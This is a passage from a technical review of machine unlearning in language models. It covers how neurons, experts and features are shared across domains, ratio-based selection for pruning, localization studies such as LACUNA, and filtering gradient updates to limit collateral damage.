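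How separate the domains look depends heavily on how many neurons each list includes. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Share of neurons listed | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain (points) | Loss, different domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
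| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

These losses overstate what deletion would achieve, because values from an alternative prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. Setting the top 0.1% to zero in Qwen2.5-32B is closer to deletion, and it lowered scores by only 1.5 to 8.5 points on other tasks in the domain and by at most 0.7 points elsewhere. Deleting a short list of specialists is therefore safe, but it leaves most of the domain's abilities in place. Deleting a longer list would remove more of those abilities but also do more damage to everything else.

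The four domains are also much broader than a typical unlearning target. Virology and immunology are probably more like two tasks in one domain than like grammar and arithmetic, so 12.9% is a better guide than 3.0% for the subjects most at risk.

### What attribution patching misses

A neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, no matter how important it is to the model's output. For example, if the activation is 300 on both prompts and the gradient is 5, the score is (300 − 300) × 5 = 0.

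Massive activations are almost constant across prompts. At the first token, where they usually appear, they are often identical. Activations in these models depend only on the current token and earlier ones, so two prompts produce the same activations up to the first token that differs. Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so their lists would not reflect a spike at the first token.

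Their ablations can't fill this gap because they covered only neurons that attribution patching had already picked. Also, if a neuron's activation is constant, replacing it with its value on another prompt changes nothing. Replacing it with its average changes it very little, which is why Sun and colleagues saw no damage when they did this to massive activations in 2024. Setting the activation to zero would reveal the dependence, but only if attribution patching had picked that neuron.

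A small overlap between tasks' lists of neurons could still include neurons the model can't function without. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues zeroed about 1,770 neurons at a time with almost no effect on other domains, while Qin and colleagues made the model collapse by masking 45 critical neurons. The two studies count different units, since Han's neurons are inside the feed-forward block and Qin's appear to be its outputs. But if 45 indispensable neurons had been on every task's list, the overlap from them would have been only 1.3%.

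A model can have thousands of specialized neurons and also a few units that every task depends on. A developer should use attribution patching to look for the specialized neurons, and record extreme activations separately to look for the shared units.

### Experts that serve every subject

In mixture-of-experts models, sharing can also be measured by comparing which experts the router selects for different subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine areas and recorded the top experts for each area in three models. The average Jaccard index between the areas' sets of experts was about 0.87. At that level, two areas in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, would share about 7.4 of their top eight experts, compared with 0.5 if the experts were chosen at random. In the layers the paper describes in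 detail, groups of two to five experts received between 30% and 70.5% of the routing weight.

These findings are compatible with Han's, because routing weight measures how much the model uses an expert, whatever the expert does. An expert that handles grammar the same way for every subject would get a high routing weight but contribute little to the difference between a right and a wrong answer about chemistry. Wang and colleagues did find that words like "the", "in" and "which" repeatedly went to the shared experts, while chemical symbols and biomedical terms were spread over many others.

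The overlap of 0.87 may be too high, because Wang and colleagues normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice prompts tend to end with the same words whatever the subject. Recording routing at the technical terms in the questions would better test whether biology and law use the same experts.

The researchers also masked the shared experts in one layer at a time in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For the three layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to more than a third. With the shared experts in the deepest of these layers masked, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Masking probably disrupted the model's ability to answer in the required format, in addition to any loss of knowledge. The experiment also lacked a control with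 random experts, which Su and colleagues included in their study of super experts.

### Distances between what to forget and what to keep

Comparing activations on the forget and retain sets is cheaper than testing neurons or experts, and theory gives some reason to expect it to work. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed gradient ascent on one example in linear regression. If x_f is the forgotten example's vector and x_q a retained example's vector, the extra error on the retained example is roughly

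extra error ≈ c × (x_q · x_f)²

where c does not depend on x_q. For vectors of equal length, a retained example with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the forgotten one would suffer nine times as much as an example with 0.2. Dolgova and Stich measure the error against a model retrained without the forgotten example, so it excludes any loss that a perfect removal would also cause. They saw the same trend in small image classifiers.

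The theory also covers a model that learns random labels for the forget set while training on the full retain set. In the limit, the model matches a retrained one on every retained training example, but it can still be wrong on new examples that overlap with the forgotten ones. A developer who tests only on the retain set would miss these errors.

Studies of language models find a similar pattern. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set lost more of their original answers. *GONE* (2026) reports a 10% gap in the probability of correct answers between the retained facts most and least similar to the forgotten ones.

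*PreUnlearn* tests whether such distances can predict damage in advance. It uses 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with gradient ascent and no retain loss:

| Passages tested | Perplexity after ÷ before | Change in multiple-choice accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | −9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | −3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | −2.9 |

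The perplexity results are consistent with broad sharing, because the damage declines with distance from the target. But accuracy fell almost as much on other topics as on the same topic, so some of the damage appears to be general. Disturbing high-magnitude units could cause general damage, and so could changing directions that represent ordinary words.

The most predictive feature was the distance between the average vector of the forget passages and that of the test passages. These vectors come from a separate text encoder, so the distance measures how similar the passages are in subject matter, not how much they share inside the model. For Llama on topics left out of the predictor's training data, the average vectors alone gave rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the unlearning method. All 80 features together gave 0.54 to 0.59. Elsewhere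 the paper reports correlations of up to 0.93 for what seems to be the same kind of test and doesn't explain the difference. Until someone resolves this, the predictor is best used to decide which subjects to test first, not to estimate the damage to each.

Sometimes a developer can know in advance that the next update will damage the model. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a hardness score and a threshold above which no small update can achieve the required forgetting without making the model worse on the retain set. The stricter the forgetting requirement, the harder it is to avoid that damage. The score applies to one update at a time, so a score below the threshold at the start doesn't guarantee that the whole run will be harmless.

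Cheng and colleagues compare pathways inside the model instead of distances. For each forget example, they find the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that matter most to the answer, and compare them with those used by examples known to be easy or hard to forget. On TOFU, averaged over four unlearning methods, the hard sets scored 43.7 for forgetting and 64.3 for retained knowledge, compared with 61.1 and 68.0 for the easy sets. So the hard sets were forgotten less well, and unlearning them damaged other knowledge more. The difference in damage would probably be larger if both sets had been forgotten equally well. However, they found their reference examples by running unlearning several times, so their score can't be computed entirely in advance.

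### Changing entanglement while keeping everything else the same

All of these comparisons vary what the model has to forget or what it is tested on. Knowledge close to the target may be damaged more for reasons other than shared components, such as being rarer in the training data. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) addresses this by varying the model and keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

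The experiment used six models with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. Each model was trained with selective gradient masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. This form of gradient routing lets biology articles update only a small part of each layer. That part was not deleted afterwards, because the masking was used only to vary how entangled biology was with everything else.

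To measure entanglement, the researchers averaged each article excerpt's final-layer activations over its tokens and scaled the result to length 1. This gave one point per excerpt and 1,024 points per domain. They then compared the points for biology with those for retained topics in three ways:

- The variance entanglement score compares the spread within each group with the separation between the groups, so it is lower when the groups are more distinct.
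- Maximum mean discrepancy passes the points through a set of similarity functions and measures the squared distance between the two groups' averages. It is higher when the groups are more distinct.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto 512 random directions, measures how far the points of one group would have to move to match the other along each direction, and averages the squared distances. It is also higher when the groups are more distinct.

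Biology separated from the retained topics on all three measures as the share of masked training grew, and the biggest change came between 40% and 60%. The retained topics also separated from medicine, chemistry and earth science, although the training had treated all of these as non-biology. This unintended separation was only a quarter to a third as large as biology's.

The researchers then used three methods to make the models unlearn biology. They compared the models at the same level of forgetting, when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5. The table shows how much less the loss on other topics rose in the most disentangled models than in the model with ordinary training.

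| Method | How it removes biology | Retained topics | Topics close to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less probable, especially tokens the model predicts confidently | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times smaller | Slightly smaller |
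| RMU | Steers activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent. For weight divergence regularization, the standard errors overlap. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference is between two tiny losses, and the model with 20% masked training did about as well as the most disentangled ones.

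Separating biology from other topics eliminated about three quarters of the damage from weighted gradient ascent. This is the best evidence so far that broad sharing causes collateral damage, because the separation should have made little difference if a few high-magnitude units had caused most of the damage.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models. It probably made biology knowledge more localized, because the masking concentrates it in one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer. Unlearning may do less damage partly because the knowledge is in fewer places. They also didn't measure massive activations, so they can't rule out that the training affected those.

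Size is another limitation, because the smallest model in Han's main analysis is nearly 100 times as large, and larger models may share components differently. The six models also fall into two clusters, at 40% masking or less and at 60% or more, so they don't show whether damage rises steadily with entanglement. The entanglement measures cover only the last of 16 layers, while RMU changes layers 5 to 7. Measuring entanglement in those layers might explain why RMU's results are less regular.

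### Whether entanglement predicts what leaks

Entanglement could also affect how much of the target survives. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested this with questions about Harry Potter and about US senators in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They measured entanglement in the source texts, not inside the models. For each subject, they built a graph that links names appearing together, and scored a prompt by

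score = sum over names of (times mentioned) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central name)

A prompt that mentions both Harry Potter, who is a central name, and a character two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72. This score measures connections among the facts to be forgotten, whereas the other studies measure overlap between the forget and retain sets.

Before unlearning, the models were more likely to answer high-scoring prompts correctly, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with a method that trains the model to give generic answers, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, they became negative, between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent updates those parameters repeatedly.

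They also rewrote prompts to raise or lower the score without changing the question, and concluded that entanglement causes the difference. Raising the score increased correct answers from 11% to 69% after generic-answer training but reduced them from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. However, raising the score means adding names to the prompt, and these clues alone could explain the increase.

Some of their other results don't fit the reversal after gradient ascent. Before any rewriting, the gradient-ascent models answered 37% of the high-scoring prompts correctly and only 13% of the low-scoring ones, but a negative correlation would suggest the opposite. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average score of the four styles tested, yet after gradient ascent they got more correct answers than plain questions in all eight combinations of model and subject.

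Shah and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict, before unlearning, which prompts would still get correct answers. Given one prompt that did and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 83% of the time. But the classifier used the unlearning method, the model's size and the style of the prompt as well as entanglement, so this figure doesn't show how well entanglement predicts by itself. The classifier was only partly successful on a subject it had not seen in training, which is the situation a developer with a new removal target would face.

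## Choosing which weights, neurons or features to change

After estimating the overlap, a developer has to choose which parts of the model to change. Many of the parts that matter most to the target capability matter just as much to everything else, so a ranking based on the target alone puts shared components near the top. For example, virology papers consist mostly of ordinary English, so the neurons most active on them include neurons for grammar, punctuation and common words.

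Suppose neuron A has an importance score of 10 on the forget set and 9.5 on the retain set, while neuron B scores 2 and 0.1. Ranking by forget score alone puts A first, but removing A would harm the model's performance on other text almost as much as on virology. Dividing each neuron's forget score by its retain score gives about 1.05 for A and 20 for B, so ranking by this ratio puts B first.

The ratio can mislead too. A neuron that scores 0.02 on the forget set and 0.0001 on the retain set has a ratio of 200, but removing it would hardly change anything. Some methods therefore add a small constant to the retain score. With a constant of 0.01, this neuron's ratio falls to about 2, while B's is still 18. The ratio also depends on what the retain set contains. If the set has no immunology, a neuron that serves both virology and immunology appears to serve only virology.

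High-magnitude units should usually be safe from selection, because a neuron that produces a massive activation has nearly the same value on any text, so its ratio is close to 1. But passages of unequal length can push the ratio away from 1. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 300 at the first token and 0.1 at every other token. Its average is 3.1 over a 100-token passage and 0.4 over a 1,000-token passage, so short forget passages and long retain passages would give it a ratio of nearly 8. Cutting all passages to the same length avoids the problem.

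### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used the ratio to prune neurons from language models. They tried four measures of a neuron's importance on a dataset, where z is its activation:

- how often z is above zero
- the average absolute value of z
- the root mean square of z, which gives more weight to large activations
- the standard deviation of z

Each neuron's score is then

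score = importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε)

where ε is the small constant. They pruned the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recalculated all the scores and repeated this until none were left. Recalculating helps because other neurons sometimes take over the work of those already gone.

Researchers pruned OPT 6.7B to remove its ability to write code while trying to preserve its ability on general text. When accuracy on code fell by about 35%, accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. The loss on general text therefore rose from a seventh of the loss on code to a quarter, as expected if the pruning reached specialized neurons first and shared ones later. The decline was gradual, which fits broad sharing. However, Owen and colleagues found that this was one of the models that losing massive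 activations did not harm, so a sudden collapse was unlikely anyway. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

The result for Llama 2 7B is more informative about high-magnitude units. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons to make it less toxic. Toxic comments fell from 1.5% of its output to none, while perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94 and MMLU accuracy fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. Zeroing four massive activations ruins this model, so pruning by the ratio must have left enough of the neurons that produce them intact.

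Neurons seem to be more specialized in some models than in others. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned neurons and compared the accuracy lost on code with the accuracy lost on general text. In OPT 1.3B, the largest gap was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia 1.4B, it was about 46 for both. The researchers suspect the cause is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. OPT's developers used dropout in its feed-forward layers, and Pythia's did not. But the two models also differ in other ways, so a proper test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

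### Selective synaptic dampening

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) had already applied a similar ratio to individual weights in image classifiers. It measured a weight's importance by its Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability for the correct answer with respect to that weight. A large value means that a small change in the weight would change the prediction a lot, whereas a large activation shows only that a neuron is active.

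They first considered setting every weight with any importance to the forget set to zero. They rejected this because most weights have some importance to it, so the rule would destroy performance on everything else. Their method changes a weight only if

F_forget > α × F_all

where F_forget is its importance on the forget set and F_all its importance on the whole training set. It then multiplies the weight by

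β = min(λ × F_all / F_forget, 1)

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that is nine times as important to the forget set stays as it is, and one that is 20 times as important shrinks to 5% of its value. Every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value at these settings, so the shrinking is nearly the same as pruning, although Foster and colleagues present it as more gradual. They used these settings for all their CIFAR tests with ResNet18, a standard image classifier.

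To make a classifier forget the rocket class in CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes, the method changed 1.7% of the weights. In ResNet18, accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%. A model retrained without rockets scored 72.8% on the other classes, so the method did little damage to them. But an image class is easy to target because a classifier has a separate output for each class, whereas a language model uses the same vocabulary for virology as for everything else.

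### Later uses of the ratio

Recent methods keep the ratio but apply it to different units. *Forgetting Only What Matters* compares whole layers, dividing the size of each layer's gradient on forget data by its size on retain data. It computes these ratios once, on the original model, and uses the resulting list throughout. This takes little compute but is coarse, because a layer with a high ratio still contains many shared neurons. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) computes a gradient ratio for individual weights and adds noise to the ones it selects.

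How a method combines and scales the scores also affects which components it selects. *PPU-Bench* (2026) describes MANU, a method for models that handle images and text, which adds up four importance measures before taking the ratio. They include how often a neuron is active, which can't exceed 1, and the variance of its activations, which has no upper limit. If a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 50, the variance is 2,500, so the other measures barely affect the sum. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a version of dampening that divides each weight's ratio by the largest one in its layer. The top weight in every layer then scores 1, so any threshold below 1 selects at least one weight per layer, even in layers that have little to do with the target.

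Selected weights can be retrained instead of deleted. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses a ratio of Fisher information to choose which weights to update in further training. Retraining is less destructive than pruning because a weight that serves two purposes can move to a value that still works for one of them.

This leaves open how to treat components that matter to both the forget set and the retain set. *CLUE* (2025) separates neurons that affect only the forget set from "conflict neurons", which affect both. It trains the forget neurons with the forget loss alone, then the conflict neurons with both the forget and retain losses. *Forget-It-All* (2026) reports the same conflict in image generators. Pruning every neuron on its list removed the unwanted concepts but produced poor images. Sparing a small share of neurons that respond regardless of the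 concept made the images much better, but sparing too many weakened the forgetting. Some of the target knowledge evidently depends on shared neurons, so no ranking can remove that part without harming other capabilities.

### Features as an alternative to neurons

A neuron that responds to both viruses and French cooking is a poor unit for removal, however well the developer ranks it. Sparse autoencoders, which PISCES uses, offer smaller and cleaner units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explains how to train one. The autoencoder turns an activation vector into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction per feature, scaled by the feature's value. Training minimizes

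loss = (distance between original and rebuilt vector)² + α × (sum of feature values)

The last term favours explanations that use few features. To suppress a feature, the developer sets its value to zero and rebuilds the vector.

As with PISCES, edits to features miss whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses a fidelity score to measure how much the autoencoder captures. If the original vector has length 10 and the reconstruction error has length 2, the fidelity is 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

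*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao et al., 2025) compared features with neurons on factual questions in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Suppressing the most active feature after a feed-forward block cut the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times as much as suppressing one neuron. Suppressing all strongly active features cut it by about 85%, compared with about 45% for neurons. Features also responded more strongly to related facts than to others, a difference that neurons did not show.

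Part of this advantage may come from reconstruction errors. Chen and colleagues describe replacing the model's activation with the rebuilt one, so errors in it may also have lowered the probability. Rebuilding the activation without suppressing any feature would show how much these errors contributed. The researchers also ranked features by activity on the target fact alone. A developer should compute the ratio for features as well, because the most active feature on a virology paper could be one for scientific English.

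### Removing French or only silencing it

Suppressing a feature does little collateral damage, which can make features look like ideal targets. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) suggests that the damage is small because suppression removes only part of the capability. In its experiment on Gemma 3, suppressing one French-specific feature stopped the model from producing French, but the model could still understand it. The model's general reasoning, measured on MMLU, was intact.

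The edit therefore changed the model's output but left much of its knowledge in place. This may be enough for a developer who wants a chatbot that never answers in French. The equivalent for virology would be a model that no longer writes about viruses but can still interpret virology papers and use them to answer questions in another form. A low score for collateral damage means little in such a case, because the edit removed so little of the capability.

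The paper concludes that interventions on features are generally shallow, but this result doesn't support such a broad claim. The paper describes suppressing a single feature, and comprehension may depend on many others that a developer could also suppress. Languages are also unusual because people and models often understand one they can't produce well. A test that suppressed all the features for a scientific subject would be better evidence about removing dangerous knowledge.

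### Does it help to know where knowledge is?

All of these methods assume that changing the right place gives better results. In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J had learned. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", for example, they added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. By this measure, the fact is stored in the layers where restoring the activations made "Seattle" likely again.

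The ROME editing method worked no better in the layers that tracing identified. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. However, there was little variation to explain, and most of it probably came from the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% in every other layer tested. When Hase and colleagues erased facts instead of replacing them, the choice of layer still predicted success far better than tracing did.

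Causal tracing might be bad at finding facts, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested other methods and then ran an experiment that didn't require finding them. They worked with value vectors, the columns of the down matrix through which neurons write to the residual stream. On TOFU, they used NPO to unlearn a tenth of the invented authors while training only 10% of these vectors. The table gives the area under the curve of retention against forgetting as unlearning proceeds, so higher is better.

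| Value vectors trained | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Chosen by activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random choice beat all three localization methods, although Lee and colleagues had to adapt WAGLE and MemFlex, which normally select other units.

The researchers then put the knowledge in a known location themselves. After training a model on the authors it should remember, they taught it the authors it should forget while updating only a random 10% of the value vectors. To unlearn these authors, they trained either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods, two models and two measures, training the same vectors never gave a significantly better result, and no p-value was below 0.3. Each setting had only five random seeds, so the tests could have missed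 a small advantage, but the averages favoured the different vectors almost as often as the same ones.

Suppose one vector adds 3 to the model's score for "Paris" after a question about France. Setting that contribution to zero removes the answer, and so does training another vector to subtract 3. The two models give the same output, but the second still contains the fact, along with a vector that cancels it. Lee and colleagues measured how well the models forgot and what they kept, but their main experiments don't include relearning, which might have distinguished the two cases.

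In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues tested relearning and made the best case for localization. They argue that causal tracing and attribution patching tend to find the wrong components. When a model states which sport an athlete plays, early feed-forward layers look up the sport and add it to the athlete's representation. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Because both methods trace effects on the output, they favour the extraction components, which many facts share.

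"Mechanistic Unlearning" tested edits to the layers where Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B look up an athlete's sport. It found these layers by training probes, which are small classifiers, to read the sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. It then edited the models to give a different sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained them on half of the original answers and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After the causal-tracing edits, probes could still read almost every original sport in early layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

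The evidence is narrow, though. This was the only task in the study that gave a useful relearning result, because the others were too easy or too hard to relearn for every method. For example, when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of all basketball players at once, most choices of where to edit did about equally well. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis of simple facts with only three possible answers, and nobody has an equally clear account of the steps a model takes to answer a virology question.

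*Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani et al., 2025) also supports localization on ordinary measures. It reports that training only the critical parameters gave better trade-offs between forgetting and accuracy than earlier methods. So the dispute is partly about which localization method to use and partly about what counts as success. Results from Hase and colleagues and Lee and colleagues cast doubt on whether finding the right location is needed to change a model's answers, but Guo and colleagues suggest that it may be needed to make the change last.

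### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for this question by planting personal details in known weights. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of general text and details about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, scattered across most of the model. Using a form of gradient routing, they let text about a group update only that group's weights, while general text updated all weights. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize enough of the details.

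Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set. The researchers then unlearned email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers in separate runs, using four methods:

- SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that trains the whole model
- MemFlex, which uses gradients to pick modules where forget and retain data differ
- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME that steers its changes away from preserved knowledge
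- OracleGrad, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and may change only the weights that hold the target

The researchers give OracleGrad the correct list of weights, so it shows what perfect localization could achieve and is not meant for practical use.

Their localization score is the probability that a random weight from the target's list changed more, or more in the direction that reverses the planting, than a random weight from outside it. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. These are the results for email addresses:

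| Method | Localization score, 1B | Forgotten text still correct, 1B | Retained text correct, 1B | Change in MMLU, 1B (points) | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

OracleGrad's score is high by construction. It probably falls short of 1 because some of the permitted weights didn't change. If 83% of them had changed and the rest tied with the unchanged weights outside the list, the score would be 0.83 + 0.17/2, or about 0.915.

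SimNPO removed the personal details well, even though it changed the right weights only slightly more than the others. But it lowered the MMLU score of the larger model (7B) by 25 to 31 points across the four kinds of personal detail, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues did not examine why. Either explanation of collateral damage could account for a loss of this size, so this would be a good case for the restoration test.

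They also tried to recover the forgotten details by briefly training each unlearned model to answer questions about other people's details. They then asked up to 200 times about each of 100 forgotten people and counted how many had a detail leak at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and MemFlex and AlphaEdit leaked a large share, but SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for phone and licence numbers. OracleGrad and SimNPO leaked the same people's licence numbers, which suggests that some details are hard to remove with any method. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, with a localization score of 0.500.

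A model can also partly guess an email address from a person's name, so some leaked addresses may be guesses rather than memorized. This makes leaks hardest to interpret in the email field, which is also where correct localization has its clearest advantage.

The larger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its training objective and, in the 7B model, in its learning rate. It also changes at most 15% of the eligible weights, which might protect other abilities wherever those weights are. Lee and colleagues controlled for this by training an equally large random set of weights, and the advantage of the correct location disappeared. Boglioni and colleagues report no such control, but they have released the models and the lists of weights, so other researchers can run OracleGrad on a random 15% of the weights and repeat the leakage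 test. This would show whether the right location makes forgetting last.

### How closely planted knowledge resembles natural knowledge

Knowledge from ordinary training could be easier to find than LACUNA's, because ordinary training makes the largest changes to the weights with the largest gradients, while LACUNA puts a fact in a random list of weights. The gradient for an entry in a down matrix is the activation of its neuron multiplied by the error signal in its channel, whether or not the researchers allowed that entry to change when they planted the fact. Gradient-based unlearning is therefore not much more likely to change the planted weights than their neighbours, and scores near 0.5 are unsurprising. After ordinary training, the gradients for learning the fact and for removing it would probably be large at many of the same weights, so SimNPO might score higher.

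In another respect, natural knowledge is harder to remove than the details in LACUNA, because related subjects such as virology and immunology share concepts. LACUNA keeps the details to be forgotten and the details to be retained in separate weights, and one person's phone number is unrelated to another's. Wybitul and colleagues distinguish localization, or where knowledge is stored, from entanglement, or how much structure it shares with other knowledge. A fact could be stored in a few weights that have many other uses, or in many weights along a direction that nothing else uses.

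LACUNA hints that two kinds of knowledge may use the same weights without depending on the same combinations of them. General text also updated the weights that hold personal details, but OracleGrad could change those weights with almost no drop in MMLU score, helped by its retain loss. If so, a list of directions in weight space would be more useful than even an accurate list of weights.

Some natural knowledge seems to be concentrated in single parameter vectors. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, searched two ordinary language models for vectors that each encode a recognizable concept, and found hundreds. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract with adversarial prompts. The search could find only concepts that one vector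 expresses clearly, so it can't show how much knowledge is stored this way.

Boglioni and colleagues doubt that knowledge in ordinary models is always localized enough to find. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later.

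## Keeping the change out of shared directions

A developer can let training change any weight but remove from each change the part that would affect how the model processes other text. The developer can calculate the size of that part from the arithmetic of training.

### How an update reaches other text

A matrix W turns an input activation a into an output W·a. For each token, training also computes an output gradient g, which records how the loss would respond to a change in each entry of the output. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢ × aⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product of g and a, a grid that holds every entry of g multiplied by every entry of a. Plain gradient descent adds up these grids over the tokens of the forget set and subtracts a small multiple η of the sum:

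ΔW = −η Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

Suppose the changed matrix then receives an activation b from some other text. Its output shifts by

ΔW·b = −η Σₜ gₜ (aₜ·b)

The other text enters this formula only through the dot product aₜ·b, so the update affects any input that overlaps with the forget activations.

In a simple example, the forget activation is (3, 1) and the retain activation is (3, 0). The first coordinate might stand for English prose about biology and the second for one hazardous fact. The forget activation's dot product is 10 with itself and 9 with the retain activation, so an update along it changes the output on retained text nine tenths as much as on the target. If the developer removes the first coordinate from the update, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the effects fall to 1 on the target and 0 on retained text. A step ten times as large then restores the forgetting without changing the output on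 retained text.

Real activations rarely separate so neatly. For a retain activation of (3, 0.2), the original update has an effect of 9.2, and the filtered and enlarged update still has an effect of 2.

The damage also depends on the output gradients. If h is the output gradient on the retained text, the loss there changes by about −η (g·h)(a·b). If the cosine similarity is 0.9 between the activations a and b and 0.2 between the gradients g and h, the combined overlap is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A method can therefore reduce the damage by filtering the activations, the gradients or both.

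Sondej and Yang measured the combined overlap in Llama 3.2 1B. The gradient for forgetting that the capital of France is Paris had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the gradient for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid. Its similarity with the gradient for forgetting the Paris fact in another language was 0.54 for German but only 0.04 for Portuguese. A small step along the Paris gradient would therefore harm the Madrid fact, which has the same sentence pattern, far more than the Paris fact in Portuguese. These comparisons show how little of an ordinary update is specific to its target, although they compare gradients rather than the results of unlearning runs.

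### From single weights to directions

A 2025 progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, describes an early attempt to filter updates weight by weight. Its method, disruption masking, changes a weight only if the forget and retain gradients have the same sign for that weight. This worked better than A-GEM, an older technique that removes the forget gradient's component along the average retain gradient. A small A-GEM step leaves the average retain loss unchanged, but the loss on one retained fact can still rise if the loss on another falls.

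Masking single weights has a weakness because every weight in column j of the outer product has the factor aⱼ, so an overlap in one input coordinate affects the whole column. Sondej and Yang used the fact about Italy's capital to decide which parts of the French update to block, then measured the harm to the fact about Spain. When they blocked single weights, the harm was 33% as large as the intended effect on a paraphrase of the French fact, compared with 5% when they blocked whole rows and columns.

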